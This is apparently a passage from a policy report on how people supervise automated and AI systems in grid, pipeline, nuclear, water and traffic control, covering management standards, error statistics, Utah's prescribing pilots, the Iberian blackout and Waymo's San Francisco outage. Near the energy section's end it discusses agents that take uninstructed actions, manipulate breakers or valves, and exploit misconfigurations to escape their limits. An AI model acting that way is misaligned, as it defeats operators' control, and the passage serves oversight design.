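Workload has clearer effects, but automating more of the work can help or hurt. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting a higher workload than was usual for them, and also when they were more tired. However, the group with more automation recovered more slowly. Older cockpit research that Bainbridge describes suggests that the effect of automation depends on the load. People controlled a single simple task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another study she cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

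Operators' feelings are not yet a dependable guide for adjusting automation, although Griffiths and colleagues suggest using them that way. In their earlier experiment, students who trusted the software more than usual were slower to deal with its failures, but in the new one, higher trust was associated with catching more failures.

Bainbridge first suggested training operators by letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Where that is too risky, they need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Training can also include failures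 of the automation itself, so that operators have practised handling them before a real one occurs. Earlier research had found that such training affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used it, so their participants may have coped worse than well-trained operators would.

As software improves, operators need more training in how to step in when it fails. Operators who deal with alarms all day get this practice on the job. If the software needs their help only once in three years, almost all their practice has to come from exercises, which the company has to pay for even in years when the software's record makes them look unnecessary.

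## What managers review, and how

Managers decide whether to pay for those exercises. At the grid company, they also decided to let the software propose switches, and they will have to decide what to do when the vendor sends a new version or the software recommends the wrong line. These decisions heavily affect how much an operator's approval is worth.

### The decisions above the control desk

A useful authorisation specifies which actions the software may take and under what conditions. A manager might let the software propose switching operations on 40 lines but open breakers by itself on only five of them, and on none while a storm warning is in force. The manager also sets the probability at which the alarm sounds, and may have to hire another operator if a lower setting produces more alarms.

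Each update needs a new decision, because a new version of the model may fail in cases the old one handled well. Engineers can run the new version on a year of stored grid data and study every case where the two versions disagree. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), asks for special attention to new releases in its non-binding guide to human oversight under the EU's AI Act. This applies to new data as well as new models, for example when an insulin pump's software starts to cover more illnesses.

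Managers also choose who supervises. EU law requires deployers to assign supervision to competent people, but McClune (*AI's human in the loop means you*, 2026) complains that nobody says exactly who that person is. McClune relays a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Grading answers is very different from controlling a grid, but a reviewer with too many cases has the same temptation, and a second opinion from similar software may repeat the original system's mistake.

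After an incident, investigators need to know what the software proposed and what the operator did, and AESIA wants the system to log both. Investigators would also want to know when each happened. An operator who approved a bad switch in four seconds with 30 alarms waiting probably needs fewer alarms, while one who studied it for five minutes may need better training or a better display.

Someone must also be able to withdraw the software's authority at any hour. AESIA asks for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the service.

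### What the frameworks ask of management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Top management must set a policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Top management must then review the system "at planned intervals", using audit results, measurements and trends in past failures. The standard also lists 38 controls, and an organisation must justify leaving any of them out. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation complies.

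The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and has no certificate. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The organisation defines who oversees each system and how, and assigns people to override or deactivate any system whose results no longer fit its intended use.

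Neither document sets a tolerable error rate, a number of decisions to check or a mode of supervision. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how often to hold reviews, and NIST states that its framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Two grid companies could therefore both earn a certificate even if one requires human approval for every switching operation and the other requires none. The certificate has some value because an auditor can ask who made that choice and on what evidence, but it covers only the process for choosing, which can be careful and still produce a bad choice.

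AESIA is more specific. Its governance model calls for a team that includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and for procedures that cover everything from the first design to daily use. The model also includes regular risk assessments and training that ends in a test. The provider supplies guidance on governance, which the deployer adapts to its own organisation.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when the volume of actions is high, and advises against a human on the loop because the effects may be hard to reverse. AESIA uses "on the loop" to mean a person who reviews the system's actions afterward and can reverse them. An operator who watches the software and can stop a switch halfway does not fit that definition, so a company could follow the guide's advice and still misunderstand it. The guide's two worked examples, the insulin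 pump and a system for granting family aid, both leave time for a person to check the proposal, but a cascading grid failure does not. AESIA leaves the final choice of oversight mode to the deployer.

### What a clean record can prove

To review decisions after the event, someone who took no part in them judges whether each one was right, ideally before seeing what the software proposed. Suppose this reviewer finds no serious errors. If the software makes such errors in a share *p* of its decisions, the chance that *n* independent decisions contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

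(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A hundred cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 3 percent. Software that is wrong 1 percent of the time would still have a 37 percent chance of handling 100 cases without an error.

| Clean decisions | Error rates excluded | Time needed at ten decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
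| 100 | Above 3 percent | 10 days |
| 300 | Above 1 percent | 1 month |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1 percent | 10 months |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01 percent | 8 years |

If the vendor updates the model every month, the company never gets past the second row of the table unless it can show that the older versions' record still applies. The table also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who catches only 60 percent of errors, and finds none in 100 cases, could rule out only error rates above 5 percent.

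Rare disasters are harder still, because they tend to come from rare conditions. Suppose storms account for one in every 100 company decisions. A random sample of 300 will include about three storm decisions, and finding no errors in three decisions rules out only error rates above 63 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut fails for numbers this small.) Those three may also come from the same storm, so they are closer to one test than three. The company would learn more by reviewing every storm decision and every near miss, and sampling the rest at random.

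To find overloads that the software failed to predict, the reviewer has to start with the grid's measurements, pick out the lines that went over their limits, and check whether the software warned of each overload beforehand.

### Why the override rate proves little

Managers often already know their operators' override rate, which is how often they reject the software's proposals. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong. One operator rejects only those 20. Another accepts all 20 and rejects 20 good ones. Both have an override rate of 2 percent, though the first has done the job perfectly and the second has made things worse.

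An override rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A rate of 30 percent might come from poor software and alert operators, or from good software that the operators dislike. To tell these apart, the reviewer has to judge a sample of accepted proposals as well as rejected ones. A sudden change is more informative than the rate itself. If overrides fall from 8 percent to 1 percent after an update, either the software has improved or the operators have become less careful, and a manager should find out which.

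Making the rate a target would make it unreliable, because operators can lower it by approving everything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has tried to avoid a similar problem in its medical pilots, where the AI has to pass difficult cases to a person. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat such a referral as the tool working correctly, and the office writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by making fewer referrals.

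### Deliberate errors

A manager can plant errors and measure how many the operators catch. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs. In its insulin example, the software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The restriction is sensible for insulin, but it weakens the test because doctors in a training session expect mistakes and have time to look for them. Airport security software instead inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage during ordinary shifts and tells the screener afterwards. A grid company could do the same if a separate program blocked the planted switching command before it reached a breaker.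 Its operators might then start to assume that any strange proposal is a test, which would be dangerous when the proposal is real.

The test also needs more data than managers may expect. In the earlier expected-loss example, approval broke even when operators caught just under half of the software's errors. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, so the manager still can't tell whether approval is worthwhile. If they kept catching 60 percent, it would take about 90 planted errors to show that they were above the break-even point. Mixing in correct proposals would also measure wrongful vetoes. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

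### Utah's schedule for loosening supervision

Few organisations publish the steps by which they will reduce supervision of an AI system, but Utah has done so for a medical pilot. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that the state had approved Nolla Health's AI system to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The system treats only adults, can't prescribe pills, and picks from a list of approved treatments.

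ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives numbers for the stages, but the state's AI office describes them differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review decisions weekly |
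| 3 | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10 percent monthly, and every reported adverse event or disagreement at once |

Stage 1 is human-in-the-loop supervision. In later stages, physicians have no routine chance to stop a prescription before it goes out, so all routine checks happen afterward.

The two versions also differ in when a stage ends. In the first, each stage ends after a certain number of patients. In the second, the company can apply for stage 2 only after at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no missed "hard stops" in hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription, for example to someone who is pregnant. The office writes that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence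 Policy* (2026), requires the company to follow its final proposal and allows changes only if every party signs them.

The second rule is better, though weaker than it looks. If only ten of 300 patients should trigger a hard stop, catching all ten rules out only miss rates above 26 percent. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because the physicians review a prescription that the AI has already written, and automation bias could raise the figure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with over 96 percent of its system's recommendations, but that doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

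Stage 3 relies on the 10 percent sample and on patients' reports. If the AI makes one harmful error a month, the sample has a one in ten chance of including each one and a 28 percent chance of missing all 12 in a year. Patients would report some errors, but probably not those they never connected with the treatment.

A critical failure or severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and it returns the system to full physician review. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

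An older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, shows how hard it can be to agree on when to use that power. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter in which 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged immediate suspension. The department refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is reasonable if physicians catch the AI's errors, and some evidence suggested the errors were mild. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated every reported disagreement between AI and physician as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower.

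The state later tightened the conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and has removed two drugs from the list. This is the right response to the storm problem, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills are poor evidence of how well the AI handles antidepressants.

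### What a grid or a warning service would have to change

A schedule like this suits acne treatment because a wrong cream usually does limited harm, a patient can wait a day for a physician, and one bad prescription doesn't cause the next. It suits grid operation less well because none of these conditions holds there.

A grid company would have to count conditions as well as decisions. It could follow Utah's rule for groups of medicines and require a separate clean record for summer peaks, winter storms and days when a major line is out for repair. Some combinations of these conditions occur only once in several years, so the company would have to fill the gaps with simulations and recordings of past events, which are weaker evidence than live decisions.

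Utah's second stage would need the most change, because a review the next morning cannot undo a blackout. Before letting the software act, the company could run it alongside operators who cannot see its proposals. Comparing those proposals with the operators' decisions would give an agreement rate free of automation bias. The software could then start with switching actions that an operator can quickly reverse and that a conventional program has already checked.

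Returning to full human approval is also harder on a grid. Utah can do it because physicians still treat acne every day. A grid company would be most likely to need it in a storm, when operators have the least time, and perhaps after two years of hardly planning a switch themselves. Supervision should therefore be loosened only if the company keeps enough trained staff to take the work back.

A flood-warning service has too few events for any schedule based on counting. At three serious floods a decade, observing 30 would take a century, and even a perfect record would rule out only miss rates above about 10 percent. Requiring approval of every alert at first is also riskier than it is for acne, because waiting for a supervisor's approval has delayed at least one flood alert. The service could instead let the software alert local officials immediately and give a forecaster a few minutes to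 stop the message before it goes to the public.

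## Supervision in energy, water and pipeline control rooms

On a power grid, the type of supervision depends mainly on how soon a person or an automated system must act. Pipelines, nuclear plants and waterworks have their own supervision arrangements. Most of the binding rules in these sectors are older than the AI now being introduced in their control rooms.

### The grid, from a tenth of a second to the day ahead

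Protective relays act fastest. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a breaker when it detects a fault, such as one caused by a fallen tree. This usually takes about a tenth of a second or less, and no person is involved at that moment. Most relay settings are rules that an engineer can read, but learned models are starting to appear in similar equipment. CISA reports that some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance load or keep equipment in a known safe state. It names no installations, so its guidance does not show how common these models are on grids.

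Over the next few seconds and minutes, the grid's frequency has to stay near 50 cycles a second in Europe, or 60 in North America. It falls when demand exceeds supply. Power stations and batteries react first, automatically, and then a central program sends them new output targets every few seconds. The operator watches this program and can suspend it, so a human is on the loop. AI is used mainly in peripheral roles. CISA says vendors now include models that predict the grid's frequency in equipment that operators use. Tesla sells a program called Autobidder that decides when a battery should charge, discharge or offer to steady the frequency. Tesla says it uses machine learning and trades autonomously. It controls only the owner's battery, not the grid.

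Switching lines and redispatch (ordering power stations to change their output) take minutes to an hour, and the operator usually makes these decisions. The most independent software at this timescale uses conventional optimisation rather than a learned AI model. It runs in zone controllers that RTE, the French grid company, has installed to relieve overloads on regional lines automatically by changing switches, limiting wind farms or using batteries.

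Day-ahead planners decide which power stations will run and which lines can be out for repair. AI is best suited to this work because a person has hours to check a forecast. Britain's system operator, NESO, uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch grid company TenneT, only proposes plans. In July 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator, CAISO, would pilot Genie, a generative-AI program from the supplier OATI, on outage reports that engineers had been reading by hand. Genie would read and analyze the reports but would not control breakers.

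TenneT and RTE are both competent companies with overloaded lines, but they give their software very different amounts of authority. Part of the reason may be that RTE's controllers work on small zones, where a bad decision affects a limited area. Engineers can also inspect a conventional program more easily than one built by machine learning. Neither reason would oblige either company to copy the other.

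### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on a mild, sunny Monday, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid companies, presents the official investigation by 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. Its tree of causes includes no AI system, but the blackout is relevant here because it shows how little time a cascading failure leaves operators to act.

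The problem was high voltage. Voltage rises when the equipment on a grid absorbs too little reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines without doing useful work. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power, but their protection systems disconnected them when voltage went too high. Each disconnection therefore reduced absorption and raised the voltage further, pushing more generators towards their limits.

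The table combines ENTSO-E's times with the first and last entries from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page report.

| Time | What happened | Seconds after the first big loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points | 57 before |
| 12:32:57 | Loss of 355 megawatts (MW) of generation in Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Loss of 727 MW in Badajoz | 19 |
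| 12:33:17 | Loss of 928 MW across five provinces begins | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | 27 |

An operator who took the Granada loss as the alert had 22 seconds to respond before the peninsula's grid lost synchronism, and one who noticed the voltage rising at 12:32:00 would have had 79. *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026) relays the report's finding that events left "limited time for effective operational response".

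Operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in service. Operators switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

Operators had good reason to disconnect some of the missing coils, called reactors, because voltage was dipping as power swung back and forth across the grid. These swings occurred twice in the half hour before the collapse, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators also cut exports and reconnected lines. Their actions calmed the swings but raised the voltage, which left the grid more exposed to overvoltage.

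EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and warns that so many can impair operators' grasp of the situation. Grid companies typically rerun their analysis software every five or ten minutes. If most of the actions fell between nine o'clock and half past twelve, operators made one about every two minutes, so results from a tool on a five-minute cycle would often have been out of date. Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies that own Spanish power stations, paid EPRI, a research institute, for this review, so its criticism of how others ran the grid is best read as an industry position. EPRI also points out that no public report identifies the tools the Spanish control room had or describes how they performed.

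Automation did no better than the operators at preventing the grid's collapse. Both countries' emergency schemes automatically cut off customers as designed, but they were built for a shortage of power, when frequency falls and cutting demand helps. EPRI notes that cutting demand can sometimes make matters worse when a grid has too much voltage. The generators' protection systems also acted without human approval. Some disconnected generators below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and some reacted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

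The expert panel recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors, which would remove the operator from that action. It also recommends that grid operators verify generators' protection settings and make routine checks after any unexpected disconnection on an ordinary day. The blackout supports both the added automation and the added human review.

The best chance for people to prevent the cascade may have been the evening before. The panel's simulations show that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented it, while more spinning machinery to steady the frequency would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. EPRI reports that the number of power stations scheduled to help control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that one of them dropped out the night before and was not replaced. If so, a day-ahead planner had hours to schedule more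 voltage control, while the operator on duty later had seconds to make up for the shortfall.

Restoring power was slow and depended heavily on people. Portugal's grid was back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m. Crews in several regions could not restart their own areas and had to draw power from neighbouring ones, and voice links failed at generators and local distribution companies. The panel wants realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, which may be almost the only practice operators get.

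Cascades can also build more slowly. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) traces the incident to a broken wire, which disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. Generation fell unexpectedly a couple of minutes later, and overloads then grew. An operator might be able to respond within a few minutes with a prepared remedy, but probably not if they had to work one out first.

### Who may cut the power

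In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power stations in Texas, and the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles a second for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations could have disconnected to protect themselves, which might have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The operators ordered cuts to customers' supply that eventually reached 20,000 MW. Millions of people lost heat in freezing weather, and some died. The order was still almost certainly right, and an operator probably could not have given it quickly if it had first needed a director's approval.

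North American rules try to settle operators' authority beforehand. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, requires the people who run the main transmission system to earn a certificate by examination and keep it through continuing training. Its standards oblige grid companies to act to protect the system and to have plans for cutting load by hand. Other companies must obey an operator's instruction unless it would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. Formal authority may not be enough if operators expect punishment for using it. After the blackout of August 2003, a US–Canadian task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they cut load under approved guidelines.

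Europe has no equivalent certificate. EPRI notes that training standards vary between countries and that there is no collective requirement for simulator training or certification. A Spanish operator may be as good as a Texan one, but an outsider has less evidence to judge by.

NERC's requirements specify who must be qualified and who may give orders, but not how much the software may do. A company can use an automatic scheme that disconnects customers without anyone's approval, or it can leave that decision to a certified operator, and it is responsible for the result in both cases.

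### Pipelines

US pipeline rules cover the operator's working day in more detail. The federal pipeline safety agency, PHMSA, requires companies to write down the authority and responsibilities of each operator, or "controller", in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Shifts must leave controllers time for eight hours of continuous sleep. At least once a year, the company must check the alarm settings that affect safety, test its communication plan for running the pipeline manually, and review whether controllers have enough time to analyse incoming alarms and react. This review addresses the problem of one supervisor having to attend to too many machines at once, although PHMSA lets each company decide how much time is enough.

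A 2010 oil spill in Michigan shows why authority and alarms are not enough. An Enbridge pipeline broke during a planned shutdown. The control-room staff mistook the resulting alarms for a sign of a harmless gap in the column of oil and restarted the pumps twice. Seventeen hours passed before a gas company worker phoned to report oil on the ground. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, 81 percent of the spilled oil escaped during the two restarts. The staff did not follow Enbridge's rule to shut the line down if they could not resolve such a reading within ten minutes.

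A machine-learning leak detector might have raised a more convincing alarm, or it might just as easily have given the staff one more reading to explain away. An automatic shutdown at ten minutes would have helped more. Such a rule would cause some needless stoppages, but most oil pipelines, unlike a power grid, can safely stand idle.

PHMSA has since issued a 2022 rule for new and replaced pipelines of larger diameter, which requires companies to close the valves on either side of a rupture within 30 minutes of identifying it. Companies may fit valves that close by themselves or valves that a controller closes remotely, so the rule allows identical pipes to be run with or without a human in the loop. The 30 minutes begin only once the company has identified the rupture, a step that took 17 hours in Michigan and that the rule says to complete as soon as practicable.

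### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators license individual operators. In the United States, only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and anyone who operates other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator on duty. However, some reactors adjust their control rods automatically. US rules also require the automatic protection system, once triggered, to finish its sequence before anyone resets it, so an operator who suspects a false alarm cannot stop it partway.

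Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about half an hour. Safety engineers at chemical plants accept a much less strict limit, and consider 5 to 15 minutes enough time for an operator to respond. Both figures are reasonable, since a reactor accident can do more harm and the nuclear industry can afford more equipment.

The regulators have mostly explained how they will apply existing principles to AI, without setting an acceptable level of autonomy. The known uses are modest. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, uses a generative-AI tool from Atomic Canyon to search the plant's technical documents. The tool has no control over the plant, but a wrong answer about a maintenance procedure could still do harm if an engineer trusted it.

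### Water

Rules for water are less extensive, particularly in the United States, where thousands of small utilities run their own plants. States certify waterworks operators. A 2018 federal law requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including automated ones, every five years. Utilities certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done the assessment but do not submit it. In 2023 the agency told states to add cybersecurity to their routine inspections of waterworks, but withdrew the instruction that October after several states and industry groups sued.

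The most specific guidance on supervision comes from a group of states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi, whose shared design standards include a policy on unattended water treatment plants. The plant must shut down automatically on any major alarm and must not restart by itself. Staff must also be able to run every treatment function by hand. The shutdown rule works because a treatment plant with water in its storage tanks can usually stop safely. It would be a poor rule for the pumps that keep a city's pipes under pressure, because dirty water can seep into the pipes if the pumps stop.

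Water utilities often have a long time to catch an error before it harms anyone. In February 2021, an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and changed it back at once. Officials blamed an intruder, though a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. Officials estimated that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers, and other checks were in place to catch the problem. Utilities with that much time can reasonably ask a person to approve large changes in chemical dosing, but many small utilities have nobody on site at night to do it.

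### What the security agencies advise about AI

CISA and its partner agencies published the most direct official advice on AI in these control rooms in December 2025. They recommend human-in-the-loop decisions, especially for critical actions. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the company's existing process for approving changes. If the AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests adding points at which a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the system's state could trigger each one. In the overload case, the software might switch freely until any line reached 95 percent of its limit and then have to wait for the operator.

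That design saves the operator's attention for the cases that need it. It also creates the out-of-the-loop problem, because the operator takes over when the grid is already close to its limits. CISA lists keeping people in practice as one benefit of involving them, and advises training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or their own senses. Companies should also set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

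The agencies also prefer that the plant send its data out to the AI rather than give the AI a standing connection into the control network. A model that can only read exported data cannot open a breaker, however wrong it is, so its authority is limited physically as well as by procedure. Logs should identify the AI separately from any human user, which would let an investigator see whether the AI or a person decided to operate a switch.

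The advice is hard to apply literally to grid equipment that must act quickly. CISA says it may also suit older, rule-based automation, but a relay that had to wait for approval would be useless, and the Iberian panel wants one manual task automated because people were too slow. CISA's guidance is voluntary, and it notes that current international technical standards for AI are broadly designed for office computing rather than for equipment that controls physical processes. Consultancies offer substitutes for such standards. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, has a recommended practice for assuring systems that contain AI, but it also sells assurance, and no grid company has to accept its view of what is adequate.

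*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA, the NSA and others, suggests that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. CyberScoop reported that under this guidance a person should sign off high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. That division is sensible but hard to apply on a grid, where the impact of opening a breaker depends on the state of every other line at that moment. A list drawn up in advance would have to include almost every breaker or else give conditions, and the software would probably judge whether those conditions held.

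NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. None of them covers how much supervision a control room needs, but the document defines a useful category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits placed on it. One example is an agent that manipulates physical actuators, such as valves or breakers, without authorisation. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

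A grid company that adopted these terms could count such events and rehearse for them, which the agencies recommend. It would also have to assume, as the agencies do, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Telling the software to leave certain lines alone would then not be enough unless the software also lacked the access to switch them. The definition does not cover an agent that opens the wrong line while staying within its permissions, so the company would need to count such bad decisions separately.

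## Supervision in road, rail and air traffic

The list of actions that traffic-light software should not take alone is short, because the worst error at every junction is showing green to two streams of traffic whose paths cross. Equipment in the roadside cabinet blocks that combination and enforces a minimum green time and a pause before the next green. Software that sets the timings works within those limits, so most of its mistakes cause queues rather than crashes. A grid company, by contrast, would struggle to list in advance every breaker that software should not open alone.

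### Traffic signals

Google's Green Light recommends traffic-light timings but does not change them itself. It uses Google Maps data to estimate how traffic moves through a junction, and might suggest a few more seconds of green on one approach in the morning peak. A city engineer accepts or rejects the suggestion and enters any change in the city's own system, which Google says can take as little as five minutes. The engineer has days to decide, can watch the junction in person, and can restore the old timings a week later. Some cities have few engineers and hundreds of junctions whose timings nobody has revised for years, so even a mediocre suggestion may improve on them.

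Adaptive systems change the signals themselves. SCOOT, which British researchers developed in the 1970s, detects approaching vehicles with sensors in the road and lengthens or shortens each green by a few seconds. It follows rules that engineers wrote, though newer products use machine learning for the same job. Operators in a traffic control centre can suspend the automatic timings and impose a fixed plan, or hold a run of green lights for a fire engine. In many cities a police officer can also work the signals by hand at the junction. This is human-on-the-loop supervision of the whole city, since most of the time nobody is watching any particular junction.

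Draft examples from the European Commission treat AI that adjusts traffic lights as having a direct effect on road safety, unlike AI that only analyses traffic. The distinction is sensible as long as an engineer really checks the AI's recommendations. If a city accepts every recommendation within five minutes, the AI is in effect adjusting the lights with a short delay.

### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

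On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The assistant responds but does not drive the car. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait until an assistant deals with the request, so a human was in the loop for those crossings.

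*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the city's side, including the views of its fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it | SFMTA |
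| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless cars causing trouble than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

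The last two rows show how little a stop command can achieve. Suspending the service prevented new trips but did not move the cars already standing in junctions. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. San Francisco admits that it can't separate the effect of the stranded cars from that of the power cut, but it thinks its own records undercount the incidents because its staff had more urgent things to do than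 write reports. Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency crews moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four.

Neither account gives the number of requests for confirmation, how many assistants were on duty or how long a car waited for an answer. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figures for stops three weeks later, but an outsider still can't work out how many assistants would have been enough.

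Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's public account, dates the confirmation checks to its early deployment and describes them as a precaution that the company is now adapting to a larger fleet. The power cut caused hundreds of cars to send confirmation requests at once, which created a backlog like the one the storm caused at the 600 pumping stations. Apparently nobody revisited the checks as the fleet grew until they failed.

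Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspected that the backlog was due to more than a shortage of staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that the industry has poor methods for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many. Some stranded cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might help a car that another car was still blocking.

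Smith also questioned the cars' place on the SAE scale. A Level 4 car has to cope with its own failures, so Smith argues that Level 3 may better describe a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Level 3 would be an awkward label for a driverless taxi, though, because that level relies on a person to take over on request. Smith's objection seems right about the dark junctions, because Waymo treated standing still as a safe state even though it wasn't safe for an ambulance behind the car.

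### More assistants, or fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request human input. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so the cars can attribute dark signals to the power cut and send fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests, so that managers can act sooner.

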